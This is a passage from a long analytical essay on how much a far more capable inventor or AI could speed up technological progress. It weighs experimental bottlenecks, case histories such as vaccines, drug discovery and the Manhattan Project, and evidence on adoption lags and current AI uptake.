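Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" in 2008 for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, criticizes a scenario in which a new AI learns to design proteins within hours, emails laboratories to order some, and has a working nanomachine two days later.

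Kelly argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary facts aren't in it. Researchers have to get those facts from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because cells and bodies work at their own speed. Computer simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to check them against living cells and bodies, which also takes time. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

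Kelly's point about colliders is too strong. In 1928 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that led him to predict a particle with the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found it in 1932 in photographs of cosmic rays, without a collider. Dirac's prediction still needed Anderson's photographs to confirm it, and Kelly's more general point is hard to dispute. He also accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science. His argument therefore counts against a transformation within days, but it doesn't settle whether progress over several decades would be two or fifty times as fast.

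### Learning more from each observation

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a code, sending pictures of about four million binary digits each, ten years apart. People spend a decade working on each picture and infer most of the physics of the senders' universe from the first three. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

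In principle, a few observations can be enough to choose among many hypotheses. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 bits could be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal objects that most of those digits are irrelevant to the question. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. No number of webcam frames would reveal the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s using lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A few frames of a falling apple also fit many theories simpler than Einstein's, including one in which the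 ground pulls on everything.

Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would have the theory on its list, which is easier than knowing that the theory is true. But an engineer needs to know which theory on the list to rely on. titotal agrees that, given the same experiments, an AI could have deduced the laws of physics far faster than people did, but thinks it would still have needed those experiments.

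*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives a more everyday example of how little data a good mind may need. In one experiment, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which takes about 168 bits to describe. They had all seen portraits of him before, so the example shows that a few new observations can be enough for someone who already has a lot of relevant knowledge. In the biology of ageing, much of that knowledge is missing.

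### Needing fewer and faster experiments

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book about AI, accept that experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 72 minutes, a speed-up factor of 2.5. But they think research is more flexible than shopping, because a better thinker can do several things about the remaining time:

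- find the answer in existing data, or in a simulation
- find a quicker test that is just as reliable
- replace one slow test with many quick, less reliable ones run side by side
- test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards
- build equipment that runs the tests faster
- build something that works whichever hypothesis is true, and skip the test

Testing mixtures of samples can save a lot of time. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and a test takes a week. Testing the samples one after another could take 999 weeks. But a researcher can number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing part of every sample that has a 1 in that position. The positive tests show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1s, and this identifies the sample. All ten tests can run at once, so the search takes one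 week. More thought can't shorten it further without a faster test.

This possibility changes the formula. If better thinking also divides the time for building, observing and waiting by *m*, the speed-up factor becomes

1/((1 − *f*)/*m* + *f*/*k*).

With *f* = 0.4 and thinking 100 times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1.7 if *m* is one, 3.3 if *m* is two and 15.6 if *m* is ten. The value of a far more capable inventor in a laboratory science therefore depends mostly on how many experiments they can avoid or shorten. In Kelly's argument *m* is close to one, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be large, but neither side has measured it.

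Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. Overall, the project went only about 1.15 times as fast as planned. The final two years are better evidence for their view because they show how quickly work can go with better tools, but developing those tools took most of the project.

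In some systems, no amount of thought makes up for imprecise measurement. The economics blog Noahpinion gives the example of chaotic systems, where tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors in predicting the future. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week.

### The testing of general relativity

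Yudkowsky and Soares also use general relativity as an example. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light roughly as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say this test came after eight years, but the delay held up no real progress because careful thinkers already had good reason to believe the theory. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more each century than Newton's laws predict, and Einstein's theory gave the right figure.

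Einstein published the finished theory in 1915, less than four years before the 1919 eclipse. The gap of about eight years fits an earlier version from 1911, which predicted only half as much bending. War prevented a German expedition from checking that prediction during an eclipse in 1914. By the time astronomers got another good chance, Einstein had corrected the figure by reasoning alone, before any test had revealed the error. This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their own account does.

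But generations of astronomers with telescopes had gathered the data on Mercury, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had identified the discrepancy in 1859. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites. That would be faster than waiting for an eclipse, but it requires rockets and very accurate clocks, and nobody in 1915 had either.

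General relativity is also an unusually favourable case, because a few equations cover every falling body and the existing measurements were precise. In medicine, researchers often have poor data on systems with thousands of interacting parts, so Kelly's argument is much stronger there.

### Designing and testing a COVID-19 vaccine

New medicines normally go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a few volunteers, Phase 2 looks at doses and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests in a large group whether the medicine works. Moderna's vaccine, one of the first for COVID-19, went through all three exceptionally quickly. Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) gives the dates of the early steps, and NIH's *Peer-reviewed report on Moderna COVID-19 vaccine publishes* (2020) gives the later ones.

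| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine after China shared the virus's genetic sequence | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first batch, up to the first injection | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, until Phase 3 began | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 and American emergency authorisation | 27 July–18 December | 144 |

Design took two of the 342 days. If it had taken no time at all, the speed-up factor would have been 1.006.

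That figure leaves out a great deal of earlier thought. Moderna had spent ten years working on vaccines made from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. Other researchers had worked out how to hold the crucial protein of a related virus in the right shape. Thinking probably took up much more than 0.6 per cent of those years, and a more capable inventor might have had the technology ready sooner.

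Part of the testing time was fixed. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so no volunteer could contribute a result until 42 days after the first dose. The rest depended on how quickly people joined and fell ill. The trial enrolled 30,420 volunteers, and by 25 November there had been 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. With twice as many volunteers, the same number of cases would have appeared sooner.

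The phases also had to follow one another. Moderna (2020) listed what it needed before Phase 3 could start, including results from Phase 1 volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from Phase 2 and evidence of protection in animals. Someone who could reliably predict those results might have justified starting earlier, but only if regulators trusted the prediction. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* credits the speed of pandemic research to flexible regulators, trial plans agreed in advance and heavy investment. All three depended on institutions, and Deloitte found that the willingness to work this way declined as the emergency passed.

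### Why drugs became more expensive to discover

Drug discovery is the best-documented case of better tools failing to speed up a field. American drug approvals per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 and have recovered modestly since, according to the OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Thorstad also cites this decline. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, in contrast to the steady improvement of computer chips over the same period.

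Many laboratory steps became far more efficient during those years. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that a chemist could make about 800 times as many candidate molecules per year by the end of the 1990s as in the early 1980s, and that DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. If making and screening molecules had been the bottleneck, drugs should have become much cheaper to find.

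Scannell and Bosley think the bottleneck is the quality of the tests, such as experiments on cells and animals, that researchers use to decide which candidates to try in people. A test that passes 80 per cent of the good candidates and 10 per cent of the bad ones improves the ratio of good to bad eightfold. Suppose about one candidate in a thousand is good. Three such tests in succession improve the ratio 512-fold, leaving about one good candidate for every two bad ones. If each test instead passes 20 per cent of the bad candidates, the three together improve the ratio only 64-fold, leaving about one good candidate for every sixteen bad ones.

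In their model, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and patients' outcomes can cancel out a tenfold or even hundredfold gain in screening speed. A far more capable inventor could therefore achieve a lot by devising better tests. But finding out how well a test predicts patients' outcomes requires trials that compare the two.

A shortage of good tests explains only part of the fall. The OECD essay puts particular weight on old drugs becoming cheap when their patents expire. A new antibiotic or antidepressant has to compete with good ones that cost very little, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has always been less successful. Ethical standards have also risen since the 1950s, when doctors experimented on patients in ways that nobody would now permit. Because much of the hundredfold fall reflects past success and stricter rules,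 it is a poor measure of how quickly a clever mind would run into difficulties.

### Rentosertib's schedule

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company identified the protein at the end of 2019, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that reaching a drug candidate took 18 months. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), this stage usually takes two and a half to four years.

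The later stages have gone at a more ordinary pace. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The company announced the Phase 3 trial in July 2026 and planned to enrol the first patient that September. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company expects to enrol the last of 320 patients in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

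On this schedule, the whole process will take about 129 months. If the first stage had taken the usual 30 to 48 months and the other stages had taken the same time, the total would have been 141 to 159 months. AI therefore makes the whole project about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast, even though it made the first stage roughly two to three times as fast. If the first stage had taken no time, the whole project would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

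Biology accounts for less than half of the remaining time, however. Of the 48 months the plan allows between enrolling the first Phase 3 patient and winning approval, 26 are for enrolling patients, 12 are for treating the last one, and the rest are for analysis, paperwork and review. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, and could probably enrol patients faster with more. The 12 months of treatment are harder to shorten, because the trial has to show a lasting effect on a disease that progresses slowly. A more capable inventor might find something in the blood that predicts the outcome after a few weeks, but would first need long trials to show that the prediction was reliable.

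These calculations also assume that the drug works. Most candidates fail in trials, so an inventor who picked better ones would get more drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and a better inventor could raise that to one in two, the trials would yield five times as many drugs. This gain could matter far more than the months saved on discovery.

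### What money bought in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, shows how far money and parallel work can shorten a project. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942, and scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion. More than four-fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. About 4 per cent went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the bombs.

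In 1942 nobody knew which way of producing the material would work, so the project's leaders paid for several at once and started building factories before the research behind them was complete. Suppose each of three methods takes three years to try and only one works. Trying them in turn takes six years on average, while trying all three at once takes three. An inventor who could tell in advance which method would work would also need three years but would pay for one method instead of three, so in a project like this, greater ability would mostly have saved money.

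The engineers at Hanford also used the last option on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. As a precaution, they built the first large reactor with about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. The reactor shut down soon after it started up in September 1944, because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The engineers overcame this by loading the spare channels with fuel. Without those channels, they might have had to rebuild the reactor.

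The delay caused by plutonium was harder to avoid. The physicists had planned a simple bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they received the first samples made in a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would blow itself apart too early. They had reason to suspect this beforehand, but could not measure the rate without those samples. They then had to develop a much harder design, which squeezed the plutonium with explosives, and they didn't trust it without a full test. By contrast, they were so confident in the simple design with uranium that the air force dropped that bomb on Hiroshima untested.

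*Think Twice* estimates that innovation was three or four times as fast during the Second World War as before it, though it calls the figure subjective. The estimate is probably too high for invention, since two of the paper's examples, radar and the jet engine, already worked in the 1930s. The war mostly sped up their development, the stage where money and extra workers help most.

### Discoveries that waited for an instrument

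If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, and astronomers looked for this shift for almost three centuries before Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838. Earlier telescopes were not accurate enough, because even the largest shifts are smaller than 1/3,600 of a degree. This case meets most of Crawford's standards for showing that a discovery had to wait for a part.

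Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space, in 1916, but physicists took 99 years to detect them. Some of that time went on thinking, as physicists disagreed for decades about whether the waves were real. But the detector also needed lasers, which date from 1960, and mirrors steady enough to reveal a movement much smaller than an atomic nucleus.

An inventor can sometimes create the missing instrument. *Think Twice* notes that people made lenses at least 2,700 years ago and lenses were common in Europe from about 1280, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. Early glass was often cloudy, which may explain some of the delay, but combining two lenses needed no new material. As with Watt's cylinders and Lilienfeld's transistor, what matters is whether the missing tool or material itself required long experiments.

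### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some building skills are tacit knowledge, which a newcomer can't get by reading. Noahpinion's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Noahpinion argues that nobody at Zeiss knows how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of countless small techniques spread among many workers, some of whom don't notice what they are doing. It cites as evidence that Chinese companies have not managed to copy the mirrors by hacking or hiring former employees.

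That evidence is indirect, since Zeiss also has specialised equipment and guards its secrets. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the question more directly in the early 1970s, when several laboratories were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he studied succeeded from published descriptions alone. Every team that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

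A far more capable inventor might rediscover such techniques instead of learning them from others. Noahpinion suggests that factories could record workers with cameras and sensors, and that AI could use the recordings to propose many small improvements. According to the blog, this would depend more on processing large amounts of data quickly than on cleverness. The factory would still have to try each improvement, so the gain would be largest where a trial takes minutes and smallest where making a single part takes months.

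### Costs that fall with production

Making things also generates knowledge. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this learning by doing. If the first unit costs *C*, the cost of the *n*th unit is

*C* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *b* is about 0.32 for a fall of 20 per cent per doubling. The thousandth unit then costs about 11 per cent as much as the first. Solar panels have followed a similar curve since the 1970s.

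Such a curve doesn't prove that production causes the savings, because companies usually do more research as they produce more, and lower costs also attract more buyers. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared 62 technologies and found that costs followed total production only slightly more closely than they followed time, because production had usually grown at a steady rate. There is clearer evidence from a steelworks at Horndal in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years with almost no new investment, so the workers and managers must have been learning from the job.

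Where costs really depend on the number of units made, an inventor can't reach the thousandth unit's cost by thinking longer about the first. Building many units at once helps only partly, because nobody can learn from a unit before it exists. But a more capable inventor might learn more from each one. If they learned as much from one unit as people now learn from ten, they would need only a tenth as many to reach the same cost. In an industry whose total production doubles every two years, they would reach that cost six to seven years sooner.

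## Measuring the delay between invention and use

An invention doesn't change people's lives until they use it, even if it works well and costs little. A far more capable inventor might therefore produce many working prototypes while little changed in homes, farms and factories. The likelihood of this depends on how long people take to adopt inventions and what shortens that delay.

### Working out when a technology arrived

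To measure an adoption lag, a researcher needs the dates when a technology was invented and when people in a given country first used it. To follow its later spread, the researcher also needs the share of eventual users who had adopted it by each year. The date of first use is often missing because few governments recorded events such as the purchase of their country's first tractor.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a new technology usually grows by a large percentage each year at first and then slows down. If two similar countries have equally many tractors, but the number is doubling every two years in one and hardly growing in the other, the country with the faster growth probably started using tractors more recently. The paper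 applies this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
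|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Car | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

The delay shrank more in poorer countries than in rich ones. The trends that Fink and colleagues fitted imply that an invention of 1820 took about 39 years to reach a typical rich country and 93 years to reach a typical poorer one. An invention of 1980 took about 13 years to reach either.

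The fall is probably real, but the table exaggerates it. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Laboratories, so its lag includes decades of development. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after engineers had finished most of the development. Their 4G figures also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Since the data end in 2023, the lag for something invented in 2009 cannot exceed 14 years, and countries that had not yet adopted it are missing. The individual estimates are also rough, as only 57 per cent passed the researchers' quality test, which accepted dates of first use up to ten years before the invention. The personal computer is a fairer comparison with older machines, because its starting date is that of an early model, and its lag is still only 14 years.

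Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies alone explain 58 per cent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone explain 28 per cent. If lags depended mostly on the adopters, differences between countries should explain more than differences between technologies. So an inventor might be able to shorten the lag by inventing something easier to adopt. But the 58 per cent also includes the effects of anything else that changed between 1779 and 2009, such as cheaper shipping and faster news.

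First use is also very different from wide use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) therefore estimates separately when each of 25 technologies reached a country and how intensively people there went on to use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as rich ones.

### A long lag is not a slow rate of invention

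An adoption lag is the time an invention takes to come into use. It can change without the rate of technological progress changing, and vice versa, so a long lag is not evidence that technology advances slowly, though people often treat it that way. If every invention took 30 years to come into use, the technology in use could still improve as quickly as it would with a five-year lag.

Take again the case in which inventions start to arrive ten times as often but still need 30 years to develop and spread. After 25 years, daily life would have changed no faster than before. Over 50 years, the average speed-up factor would be 4.6, because 30 years at the old rate would precede 20 years at ten times that rate. With a lag of ten years, the average over the same 50 years would be 8.2. The lag therefore matters a great deal for forecasts of the next few decades.

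Shrinking lags can cause the opposite mistake. By Fink and colleagues' figures, inventors produced electricity and the internet 101 years apart, but the average country began using them 58 years apart, in about 1931 and 1989. Someone who judged the pace of invention by these arrival dates would think it was 1.7 times as fast as it was. This effect can't last, because a lag can't fall below zero.

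### Hybrid corn and the value of switching

The economist Zvi Griliches studied what determines the speed of adoption in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred strains of maize, and it gave American farmers noticeably larger harvests. In each state, the share of maize land planted with it followed an S-shaped curve:

share = *K*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *t* is the time in years, *K* is the share at which adoption levels off, *a* sets the date and *b* sets the speed. Adoption takes about 4.4/*b* years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of *K*. This took about four years among farmers in Iowa and roughly twice as long in some southern states.

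Griliches found that farmers switched faster where hybrid seed added more to their income, and that these differences in profit explained much of the difference in speed. Profit also helped explain the starting dates. Hybrid seed bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new varieties for each region, and seed companies began with the regions where they could sell most. Many Alabama farmers who seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn had no suitable seed to buy. Part of their adoption lag was development time, which a more capable breeder might have shortened.

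Both profit and experience influenced adoption. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities and found that most tried the seed on a small plot first and relied heavily on their neighbours' experience. With only one harvest a year, even a careful, well-informed farmer might need several years to be sure of the seed. Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways also found that profitable ones spread faster, but that those needing expensive equipment spread more slowly.

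If Griliches is right, a far more capable inventor would shorten adoption lags simply by producing inventions with larger benefits.

### Factories and the electric motor

Factory owners took decades to obtain the large benefits of electric power. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, so they saved little.

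The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and build lighter, single-storey factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American factories got less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power from electric motors in 1899, and only about half around 1920. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's finding that the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

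A cleverer engineer could have drawn the new layout in the 1880s and might have persuaded anyone building a factory to use it. But an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine would scrap them only if the new factory saved enough to cover its whole cost. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half still have the old layout after 20 years, however good the new one is. The engineer could have sped this up by increasing the savings or finding a cheap way to convert old buildings. Managers and workers would still have had to learn new ways of running a factory, and much of that learning came from practice.

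### Lemon juice and scurvy

Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. The cure required no new buildings or machines. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to his crew on a voyage to the East Indies, who stayed much healthier than the crews of the ships sailing with him. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sick sailors into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Yet the Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice to the whole fleet until 1795.

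Stubborn officials caused part of the delay, but Lind's result was also less convincing than it looks now. He had tested each treatment on only two men, and he believed that scurvy had several causes, including damp air. He recommended preserving the juice by heating it into a syrup, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. Captains who tried weak preparations could reasonably conclude that citrus did not work. The navy later replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Faster steamships had shortened voyages, so the mistake went unnoticed until scurvy broke out on polar expeditions in the 1870s, and some doctors then blamed spoiled meat.

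A more capable Lind could probably have saved decades by repeating the trial with more sailors and comparing his syrup with fresh juice, which would have taken weeks and cost very little. He would still have needed permission to run the trials and enough influence to get the results accepted. The physician Gilbert Blane, who helped persuade the navy in the 1790s, had powerful friends and a seat on its medical board. An able inventor without such connections might have had proof in 1750 and still waited years for the navy to act.

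### Does diffusion limit the effect of AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's economic effects will be spread over decades, as electricity's were. They argue that even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, companies would still have to turn them into products, people would have to change their habits, and organisations would have to change their structures and rules.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. It reports that most of about 50 systems for predicting people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, still relied on statistical methods several decades old. Caution is often justified. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

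The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than machinery, because delivering another copy doesn't require a factory. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that chatbots are free, whereas personal computers were expensive, and that such figures don't measure how much people use the technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

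AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest adopters, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. It adds that a system that can take instructions like an assistant fits into existing jobs without much reorganisation. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the paper is partly about what counts as use. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they cite a different survey, in which only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024.

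Bold adopters matter most where they can take customers from cautious ones. A law firm that does good work at half the price will force its rivals to respond. Air traffic control faces no such competition, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories and robots face more barriers than office work, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

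A more capable inventor could also design things that are easier to adopt, as LED bulbs are because they fit existing sockets. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this point. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. Use rose sharply once OpenAI made the program select a model automatically, so a better design did more for adoption than the months of waiting had. Noahpinion suggests that AI could also help lagging firms catch up by working out the tacit knowledge that leading firms have and they lack.

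### How many people and firms use AI

The newest figures show that most Americans use generative AI, but far fewer use it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of Americans used it in May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of these users used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15 per cent of the population, used it every day.

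Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The bureau's later data, charted by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, put the figure at 24.6 per cent by early October. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives about 41 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees. A year earlier, the published figure for these large firms was about 12 per cent, but the bureau was then asking only about AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI used in any business function, and much of the apparent jump comes from that change.

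*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries and found a much higher figure, with 69 per cent of firms using AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These are executives' impressions, and small gains are easy to miss, but a large effect on most firms would have been hard to overlook.

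### From writing code to using software

AI has already made one stage of programming much faster, so researchers can check how much of the gain reaches the later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

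| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 140 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Both figures leave out agents that work without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT Sloan, that the release figure excludes these agents because they can't release software themselves. Commits rose by 180 per cent with the agents included, but the lower figure is the fairer comparison with releases.

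Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.) If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, the output of a stage is

((*X*^(−3) + *H*^(−3))/2)^(−1/3).

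With the same human effort, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but under them even a perfect code-writer could add little while everything else stayed the same.

Other conditions may change. The data cover 2022 to 2026, when some software firms may have added AI without reorganizing their work, like the factory owners who bolted an electric motor onto an old shaft. AI systems that can review and test code reliably would remove part of the human work. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it doesn't measure whether each release is better than before.

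Once software is finished, people still have to adopt it. The researchers found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, with the sharpest rises in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. People also have limited time to spend on apps, so a new one often has to take users from an old one. A cure for a disease that has no treatment doesn't face that kind of competition, so evidence from app stores probably understates how quickly other inventions would spread.

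## Combining the evidence into an estimate of the speed-up

Each of the tests so far measures one part of how an inventor's ability affects the pace of technology. To estimate the overall speed-up, we need to know how much of the work a more capable inventor could do, how much better they would do it, and how much the rest of the work would slow them down. The main published estimates are about AI, and they range from less than twofold to about thirtyfold or more.

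### Amodei's estimate for biology

Amodei lists five things that can limit the marginal returns to intelligence: the speed of the physical world, a shortage of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

He guesses that the AI systems he describes would make biology advance at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes with little money, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or resources. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

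This reasoning has the same weaknesses as the evidence on outstanding individuals and late inventions. Repeated success can come from the Matthew effect as well as from skill. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after first noticing it. Japanese researchers came across its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody knew then what the sequences did. Biologists did not report that parts of them matched viruses until 2005, when there were many more genomes to compare, and an experiment confirmed the defensive function in 2007. A more capable biologist might have saved several of those years, but probably not most of them.

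Amodei doubts that biology could go a hundred times as fast, because some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence. He is less worried about clinical trials, many of which are long because the drugs barely work. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients.

### Jones's model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. He divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes as well as computers, can do some. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it where it helps most. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well machines do them, and a number *θ* (theta) that describes how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

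*θ* determines how to average the tasks' rates. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each going at a rate of 1, and a machine makes one of them 1,000 times as fast while the other stays the same.

| *θ* | Type of average | Rate of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 500.5 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 31.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.0 |
| Minus infinity | The slower task alone | 1 |

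At *θ* = −1 the tasks behave like sequential steps, as in Amdahl's law. Jones also allows for moving money between steps.

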